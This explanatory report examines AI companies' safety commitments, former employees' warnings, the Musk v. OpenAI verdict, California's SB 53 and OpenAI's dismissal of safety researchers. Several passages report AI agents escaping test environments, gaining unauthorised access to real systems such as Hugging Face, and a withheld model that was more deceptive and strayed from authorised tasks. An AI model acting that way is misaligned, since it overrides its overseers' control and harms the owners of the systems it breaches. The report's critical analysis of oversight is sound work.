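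That week OpenAI had countersued Musk, accusing him of using "bad-faith tactics" to slow its business. Its lawyers extended the accusation to other critics in a letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 15 May. Obsolete obtained the letter and described it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The lawyers mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and wrote that OpenAI's most powerful detractors, many of whom would profit if it faltered, had "sponsored a false narrative" about the company. The *Not for Private Gain* group replied that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had received no money from competitors.

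The twelve who signed the brief could not all say the same, because Markov worked at Anthropic. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. His employer might gain from OpenAI's difficulties, but any benefit to Markov himself would be indirect and much smaller than that loss. He therefore had more financial reason to stay quiet than to exaggerate. He also wrote on X that the filing had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". This is easy to believe, because the signatories also made much the same argument to the attorneys general, where Musk was not a party. Campbell's criticism of xAI, Musk's company, at the trial also supports Markov's statement.

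The twelve were helping a rival's lawsuit, which is a reason to discount their first-hand recollections a little, mainly for what they may have left out. Outsiders can't check most of these recollections, and a witness who wants one side to win may remember selectively. The brief was also advocacy, so nobody would expect it to include the occasions when nonprofit control had made no difference to safety. Helping the lawsuit doesn't affect the quotations, because the charter reads the same whoever cites it, and it should have little effect on the legal opinions, which readers can judge by the reasoning.

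Even if Musk sued purely to damage a competitor, that would not change what Altman told his staff in 2020.

### The change of plan and the attorneys general's terms

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still intended to create a public benefit corporation and drop the caps on profits. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit's board would be able to dismiss the corporation's directors. The *Not for Private Gain* group concluded that five of its six safeguards were still at risk and that the sixth, the profit caps, would be removed. SoftBank had agreed to invest $30 billion and could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed. Its finance chief said of the new plan that "nothing has really changed".

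OpenAI's retreat shows that the critics had described the original plan correctly, and probably that public and legal pressure worked. It isn't an admission of any past safety failure. OpenAI may have changed its plan because the attorneys general had the power to block it, whatever it thought of the former employees' complaints.

In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised version, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.

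These terms partly address the former employees' prediction that shareholders would push OpenAI to cut corners. Directors who delayed a safety fix to protect revenue would now be breaking a specific written rule. The terms don't guarantee that anyone will use these powers. To use them well, the foundation's directors need accurate information, which Helen Toner said the old board lacked. The attorneys general made no finding about whether OpenAI had rushed its tests or kept its compute pledge. The new rules will be more useful to future whistleblowers, who can cite them when describing what happened to a particular release.

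### The verdict and the time limit

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, a unanimous nine-member jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims that day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, which sets the deadline for bringing a claim. According to The American Bazaar, the cut-off was 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. OpenAI argued that any harm to Musk had happened before those dates. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported, citing The New York Times, that the jury found he had known of the restructuring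 plans as early as 2021. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not rule on the allegations themselves.

Both sides claimed more than the jury's finding supports. Musk called the decision a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury made neither finding. OpenAI had also argued that Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a rival business should defeat his claims, but Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that the jurors did not reach that defence.

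The court came even less close to deciding the safety claims. Law360 reported that each side accused the other of caring too little about AI safety, and that the judge repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on the subject or arguing about it at length. Jurors sent in questions about it, but she did not let the lawyers answer them. Outside the jury's presence, she called it ironic that Musk was warning about the risks of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit AI company. She said there might one day be a federal trial over whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial".

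The jury heard some testimony about safety reviews, including from Campbell and the former directors. The verdict doesn't affect the credibility of that testimony, because the jurors could have believed all of it and still found that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI made its compute pledge in July 2023 and launched GPT-4o in May 2024, both well after the latest cut-off. A finding about what Musk knew before then therefore can't settle whether OpenAI kept the pledge or finished the tests.

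Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He would first have to get the finding on timing overturned, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. If he succeeded, a new trial could decide whether OpenAI had broken the terms of a charitable trust. It would probably leave the safety claims undecided again, because whether OpenAI betrayed its donors is a separate question from whether it ran the tests it had promised.

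## Resignation warnings from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in 2026

Three people who left Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 published warnings that drew wide attention. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February and Jacob Coxon in September, and David Robinson wrote about leaving OpenAI in The Atlantic in October. Neither Sharma nor Coxon named a written commitment that a company had broken, and nothing in press reports of Robinson's essay suggests that he did. Coxon and Robinson argued that developers are not careful enough for what they are building, while Sharma's warning was much vaguer. Two anonymous former xAI employees said in February that the company had abandoned safety work altogether.

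### Broken rules and inadequate rules

A critic can show that a company broke a rule only with the text in force at the time and a record of what the company did. Showing that the rules are inadequate requires a case in which the company followed them and something still went badly wrong, or a serious danger that no rule covers.

Suppose a developer promises to test every model before releasing it. Weeks before a planned release, a model breaks out of its test environment and into another company's servers. The developer has kept its promise, but its rules were inadequate because they didn't require staff to contain the model during testing.

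The same incident rarely shows both that a developer broke its rules and that the rules were inadequate. If the rules required monitoring and staff switched it off, the break-in is good evidence of a breach but reveals little about whether the rules would have worked. It is good evidence against the rules only if staff followed them.

### Sharma's letter

Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from the team's creation in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. On 9 February 2026, he resigned and published the letter he had shared with his colleagues.

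The easiest statements in the letter to check are about his own work, and they favour Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* quotes his claims that he studied why chatbots flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases. Former colleagues could easily contradict any of this if it were untrue.

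His warning was much less specific. He wrote that the world was in peril from a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one (Business Today, 2026). He came closest to an accusation when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't describe an occasion when they had given in. Staff at almost any company with products to sell face such pressure, so his statement could be true even if Anthropic had kept every promise.

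Gizmodo accused Sharma of "extreme vagueposting", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* complained that he spent much of the letter praising Anthropic before reaching his point. Both are right that the letter is poor evidence against the company, but he may not have meant it as evidence, since he wrote it as a farewell to his colleagues. Some of the press also overstated his seniority. Business Today's headline called him Anthropic's head of AI safety, but he led one research team.

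That team's work would have given Sharma a better view than most former staff had of whether Anthropic put in place the safeguards its policy promised. His letter doesn't settle the question, because he may have had no breach to report, or been unable to report one.

### What Coxon alleged

Coxon resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry, according to Euronews (2026). His post on X had more than 150 million views within days. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reproduced his thread. Some of the thread's main statements can be checked much more fully than others.

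| What Coxon wrote | Kind of statement | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| He spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic | Fact about himself | Employment records |
| Executives and senior researchers soften their fears for the press and voice them in private | First-hand recollection | Other colleagues' accounts, or messages |
| Many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes | Impression | A staff survey, roughly |
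| People at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must win the race | Impression | A staff survey, roughly |
| The Hugging Face attack made agreements between US developers to slow down more viable | Judgement | Whether they reach one |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Forecast | Later models |
| "Neither company is acting responsibly" | Judgement | Argument only |

None of these statements mentions a safety framework, a skipped test or a particular release. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate under the pressure of competition, not fake.

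He was more explicit in an interview the next day. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation post was the most widely read of the year, and many readers probably thought he was alleging that safety had already been compromised.

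His answer is only weak evidence that Anthropic kept its promises. He had worked there for four months, and pretraining researchers see how fast models are improving but don't necessarily see pre-release tests or attend meetings about safeguards. He knew OpenAI for longer, but he had probably left before most of the incidents it disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026.

Coxon told Axios that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's valuation. He was answering the common suspicion that warnings about the power of AI are advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly too. Like Kokotajlo's refusal to sign his exit agreement, Coxon's quitting before his equity vested is good evidence of sincerity, but it has little bearing on whether his forecasts are right.

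### Colleagues who agreed with him

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of the post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

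This strongly supports Coxon's claim that people building AI are afraid of it, because Hubinger is the best source on his own beliefs. It gives weaker support to the claim that executives hide their fears, since the two men stated theirs in public. Anthropic could test Marks's observation about seniority with an anonymous survey.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about how dangerous the technology is, but he also disagreed about whether Anthropic was acting responsibly, the point closest to a broken promise. Coxon had written that it was not. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was "trying its best", even though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Neither Hubinger nor Marks wrote that Anthropic had broken its Responsible Scaling Policy.

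Many of their colleagues seem to share the fear. Nolan reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

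The companies' frameworks are meant to keep unsafe models from being released, so the November report that a model was held back is not by itself evidence that the companies were breaking their rules. It would point to a breach only if, for example, OpenAI had let a model reach the Critical level without the safeguards that its framework requires during development. To show this, Axios's sources would need to say which model it was and which safeguards it lacked.

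Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a prominent exception to Coxon's impression that many people at the company hadn't "internalized" the stakes. Two days earlier, he had written that an unrestrained race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. According to Nolan, Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. But he is one person, and that same week OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than Astra. Anthropic had not issued a corporate response to Coxon when The Next Web published its article.

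### Objections to Coxon's warning

Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023, a fair reminder that 150 million views add no evidence. Another Fortune (2026) writer complained that Coxon left readers anxious without answering the most important question, what to do next. That seems too harsh, because he proposed in his thread that developers agree to control their pace and said a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

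Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more substantial objection. He thinks complete human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and that Coxon's side has not proved its case about self-improving AI. He believes people will remain a bottleneck in building models and allocating resources, and that AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming will still lack intuition and creativity, so progress would speed up much less than people at the companies expect. He also thinks that working among colleagues with a "religious energy" distorts these insiders' forecasts. If so, agreement among many insiders is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may have absorbed the same assumptions from one another.

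A reader replied to Lambert that the Hugging Face breach had already shown a substantial loss of control without any self-improvement. Lambert himself sharply criticized the companies' present conduct. He wrote that they didn't seem to be watching their models closely enough and that, by OpenAI's own account, it had in some cases not known about its models' hacks for weeks. Lambert, one of the better critics of the extinction warning, therefore accepts a more modest complaint that is much easier to check.

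Lambert also wrote that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspected that he had asked advocacy groups to amplify it. Lambert still thought Coxon was acting in good faith. Planning the publicity may explain why so many people saw the post, but it doesn't affect whether the post's claims are accurate.

### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's summer of incidents

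Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, worked on its Preparedness Framework, and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, described him as a former leader of transparency work on the safety team. Writing such reports requires collecting results from the people who ran the tests, so he probably saw more of OpenAI's testing than Coxon did.

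In his essay, published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken and that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he said that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and that the problem was not a missing rule. His main argument, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch's report, was that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants*, reported that he wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" instead.

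Three of his points are checkable to some degree:

- OpenAI relies on trial and error. The company calls its method iterative deployment and has publicly defended it.
- The method produces periodic failures. OpenAI has admitted several, including the Hugging Face breach, which Robinson cited.
- The failures are growing. Someone could compare incidents from one year to the next, but a rise might partly reflect better monitoring or more disclosure.

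The second point has strong support. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart in the summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

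OpenAI admitted only that its agents misbehaved. The press reports of Robinson's essay don't link any of the 19 cases to a rule that OpenAI's staff broke. His argument doesn't depend on a broken rule, because if the culture is the problem, staff could follow every written rule and still be careless about dangers the rules leave to their judgement.

A claim about culture is hard to test. It would help to have records of how often OpenAI delayed a launch because safety staff asked for more time, and a survey of whether those staff felt able to ask. Robinson could also help with an older dispute. If the GPT-4o system card was among his 12, he may know whether staff had finished the tests by the launch.

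OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Almost any company could truthfully say this, even if its practices were still poor.

OpenAI's decision to hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model is a much better answer to Robinson's criticism. Talk 1200's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) discussed the two together. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so in this case a failed safety test did stop a launch.

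That is hard to reconcile with a culture in which launches always take priority. But OpenAI made the decision after months of embarrassing incidents, when another would have been very damaging, and Robinson was describing a period of three and a half years. One shelved model shows that OpenAI can stop a launch. To judge whether it usually does so when it should, outsiders would need to know about the launches it allowed, including any that safety staff had wanted to delay.

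Robinson resigned around the time of reports that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the two, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is the strongest candidate for a broken promise among these cases. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. A reader could accept this argument and still think Anthropic had given up the most important part of its policy, because a promise to stop matters most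 when stopping would mean falling behind competitors.

Changing a policy is different from breaking it, and Anthropic had always treated this policy as revisable. It would have broken the old version if it had kept training past the point where that version required a pause. None of the three former employees has publicly alleged that this happened. If Anthropic was close to that point in early 2026, it would have had a strong motive to change the rule, so it would be useful to know what its staff thought of its safeguards at the time.

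The dates weaken Sharma and Coxon as witnesses to this change. Sharma left in February, before Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy later that month. He may have seen a draft, since he worked on safeguards, but he didn't mention one in his letter. Coxon resigned in September after four months at Anthropic, so he joined in about May, after the company had dropped the promise. In his thread he criticised the reasoning behind the change, that Anthropic must stay in the race because nobody else will act responsibly, but he didn't mention the policy. It was The Next Web that connected his resignation to the February change, in an account of the gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct.

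A former employee who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause lost part of their reason for joining when the policy changed, much as people who joined OpenAI for its nonprofit control did. They could fairly call this a betrayal of trust, but it would be inaccurate to say Anthropic violated its policy unless they knew that it had broken the old version while that version was in force.

### Did xAI abandon safety work?

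The accusations against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, are the bluntest of 2026. In February, as many staff were leaving the company, former employees told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI and that the company had "zero safety whatsoever". They also said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and was pushing to make Grok less restricted.

It is unclear how many people made each claim. Futurism attributed both "dead org" and "zero safety" to one source, who had left earlier in the year. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* attributed "zero safety" to a second former employee, who backed up the first. Neither account names its sources or gives their jobs, so readers can't tell whether either source worked on safety. An engineer on another team might not know what tests the safety staff ran.

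The claim of "zero safety whatsoever" is false if taken literally. Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI and left in the same week, wrote in a friendly farewell post that his team had produced the company's first official risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety efforts, also left that week and thanked Musk. But the departure of people who led the safety work makes a weaker version of the claim more plausible, namely that little of that work was left by the middle of February.

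MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reported Musk's reply that "everyone's job is safety". He was defending the lack of a separate safety department more than denying it. Some companies do make every engineer responsible for safety, but an engineer responsible for both a launch and its safety review has a conflict of interest, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic use committees and designated officers.

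xAI's framework, which it published in August 2025, contains some unusually precise limits. For example, before release a model should answer fewer than one in 20 harmful requests about subjects such as biological weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A former employee could allege a clear breach by naming a version of Grok that xAI released without running these tests, or in spite of failing them. Neither of The Verge's sources is reported to have done so.

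Around the start of 2026, users made large numbers of sexualised images of real people with Grok. This is Grok's best-known failure, but it probably did not breach the numerical limits in xAI's framework, which is mainly about large-scale malicious use and loss of control over AI. The scandal is therefore much stronger evidence that the rules were inadequate than that xAI broke them.

The former employees could have cited a broken promise by xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft of the framework and said a revised version would follow within three months, but it took about six. The delay was minor compared with abandoning safety work, but anyone could prove it from the dates on two public documents.

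Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made a more specific accusation under his own name. He sued the company in a California state court, alleging that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that it was failing to prioritise safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025 before he could give a planned presentation on the subject to its leaders (Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He has money at stake, and a complaint is only one side's account. But it names an event and a month, and the lawsuit may force xAI to hand over his messages to supervisors and any slides he had prepared, which would show what he warned about and who knew. They might still not show that xAI broke its framework, because the company had published the final version only a few weeks before it fired him.

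## California's whistleblower law and OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law, SB 53, also protects some employees who report a failure to do so, but only if they tell officials or certain people inside the company. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October say they lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, which the law therefore probably does not protect.

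### What SB 53 requires of a developer

The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

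A developer that doesn't comply with its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it, so a former employee with proof of a breach has to persuade that office to sue.

Several other duties should make claims easier to check:

- By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
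- If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

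OpenAI would now be breaking the law if it published a system card as late as it did for GPT-4o and the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover. It might also have to justify a change like the one Steven Adler noticed in its fine-tuning rule, although it could argue that the change was not material.

The law does little for older claims. The GPT-4 tests in India and the hurried testing of GPT-4o happened before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power was never part of its framework, so breaking a similar promise today would not automatically violate the law.

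Developers also choose what their frameworks promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. A developer that promises to run five named tests before release risks a fine if it runs only four, and it can avoid most of that risk by promising "appropriate" tests instead.

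### Who can report a breach, and to whom

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law's rules on frameworks, public reports and incidents.

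The protection for reporting violations fills a gap that earlier critics complained about. As Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they were little use to the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter, who feared risks that weren't illegal. A tester who now reports that a required evaluation was unfinished at launch is reporting a possible violation of state law, and doesn't have to show that the model was dangerous.

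Developers may not adopt or enforce a contract or policy that stops covered employees from making these reports. OpenAI's old exit contracts allegedly required staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Such contracts would be very hard to defend under this rule. Developers can still forbid their staff to give confidential information to newspapers or outside researchers.

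The table shows whether SB 53's whistleblower chapter would protect someone who learns that a developer released a model before finishing a required test.

| Who learns of it | If they tell the Attorney General | If they tell a newspaper or an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who works on safety testing | Yes | No |
| An employee with no safety duties | No, but the state's general whistleblower law may | No |
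| A contractor | The definition does not mention contractors | No |
| Someone who has already left | The definition does not mention former staff | No |

The narrow definition was probably deliberate. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An employee fired for making a protected report can presumably still sue, or the ban on retaliation would mean little. It is much less clear whether the law helps someone who resigns before going to the Attorney General, which is the position of most of the people whose claims have become public.

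The burden of proof favors covered employees if they sue. Suppose an evaluator reports an unfinished test, and her employer fires her a month later for copying files. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her over the files anyway. Courts don't assign a number to that standard, but it is well above 50%, so a company whose explanation looked only 60% likely would lose.

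Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must send those who do monthly updates on the investigation. Officers and directors must see these reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. No law required such a channel when Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board, and she complained that the board depended on what Altman chose to tell it.

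The public may learn very little from reports made under SB 53, because California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. The state could therefore have much better evidence about a broken commitment than outsiders, who would still be relying on newspaper reports.

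### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under the law came from outsiders who had read OpenAI's published documents. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported. Its argument has four steps:

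1. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches High for cybersecurity. These are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.
2. OpenAI itself placed GPT-5.3-Codex at High.
3. OpenAI released the model apparently without those safeguards.
4. SB 53 requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, so the release broke the law.

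OpenAI rejected the first step. It said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. The system card released with the model had explained this reading. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

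The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could know this, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework's criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. An analysis for the California Assembly lists his group, under the name Encode Justice, among the bill's sponsors, so he isn't a neutral reader.

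By calling the wording ambiguous, OpenAI conceded that someone could reasonably read it the Midas Project's way. It also published its narrower reading only when it released the first model to which the rule might apply, when it had the most to gain from that reading. Records from 2025 showing that the people who wrote the framework already understood the rule narrowly would be good evidence for that reading, and much stronger than minutes from the week of the release.

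OpenAI might be penalized even for an honest misreading. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements but not failures to comply with a framework. If a court decided that the text did require the safeguards, OpenAI's good faith would probably affect the size of the penalty more than whether it had to pay one.

The complaint does well on the four questions for grading a claim. It identifies a written commitment, a model and a release date, and anyone can check its main source. Evidence that the safeguards were in place would refute it. An insider could add what the documents leave out, such as how staff understood the rule before February. A testing team member who knew this would very likely be a covered employee and could tell the Attorney General without OpenAI's permission.

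The alleged breach is still unproven. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a ruling since. Nolan also reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, but nothing public connects the subpoena with GPT-5.3-Codex.

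Since May, OpenAI has had a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties. If someone made the same complaint about a newer model, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 binds it only to that document, so breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework does not violate the law.

### Rules in Europe, New York and Congress

EU law protects public disclosure more generously than California law does. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those developers, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act. The directive extends to contractors and former workers, and it can protect people who go to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on their report or the danger is imminent. It may do little for someone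 employed by OpenAI in San Francisco.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places duties similar to SB 53's on large developers and takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower chapter. The state's general labour law protects former employees and contractors who report dangers to a supervisor or public body, but not people who go straight to the press.

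Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The one closest to SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws, with public frameworks, model reports and incident reporting. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would enforce it, and states would permanently lose the power to enforce their own rules. A draft the sponsors circulated in June would have overridden state laws for only three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

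Permanent federal pre-emption could leave whistleblowers worse off even if the federal duties were identical to California's. Mowshowitz points out that if the under secretary did not want to enforce the law, nobody else could. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. An employee could then report a breach to a federal official who did not want to pursue it, and California could no longer act.

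Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large providers to be able to shut a model down and would leave state laws in place. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to widen the whistleblower proposals before it. None of these bills appears to have become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

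### Three dismissals and three explanations

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the breach. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

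They published their accounts a week later, in posts on X and in a four-page letter dated 8 October.

| | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
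| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him this reason only orally, with no details of what he had said or when, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that board members and senior executives knew of this work and that Balesni understood them to support it. They also say Wang once clicked on a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

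The three denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. They had also heard rumours of an accusation about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never put it to them.

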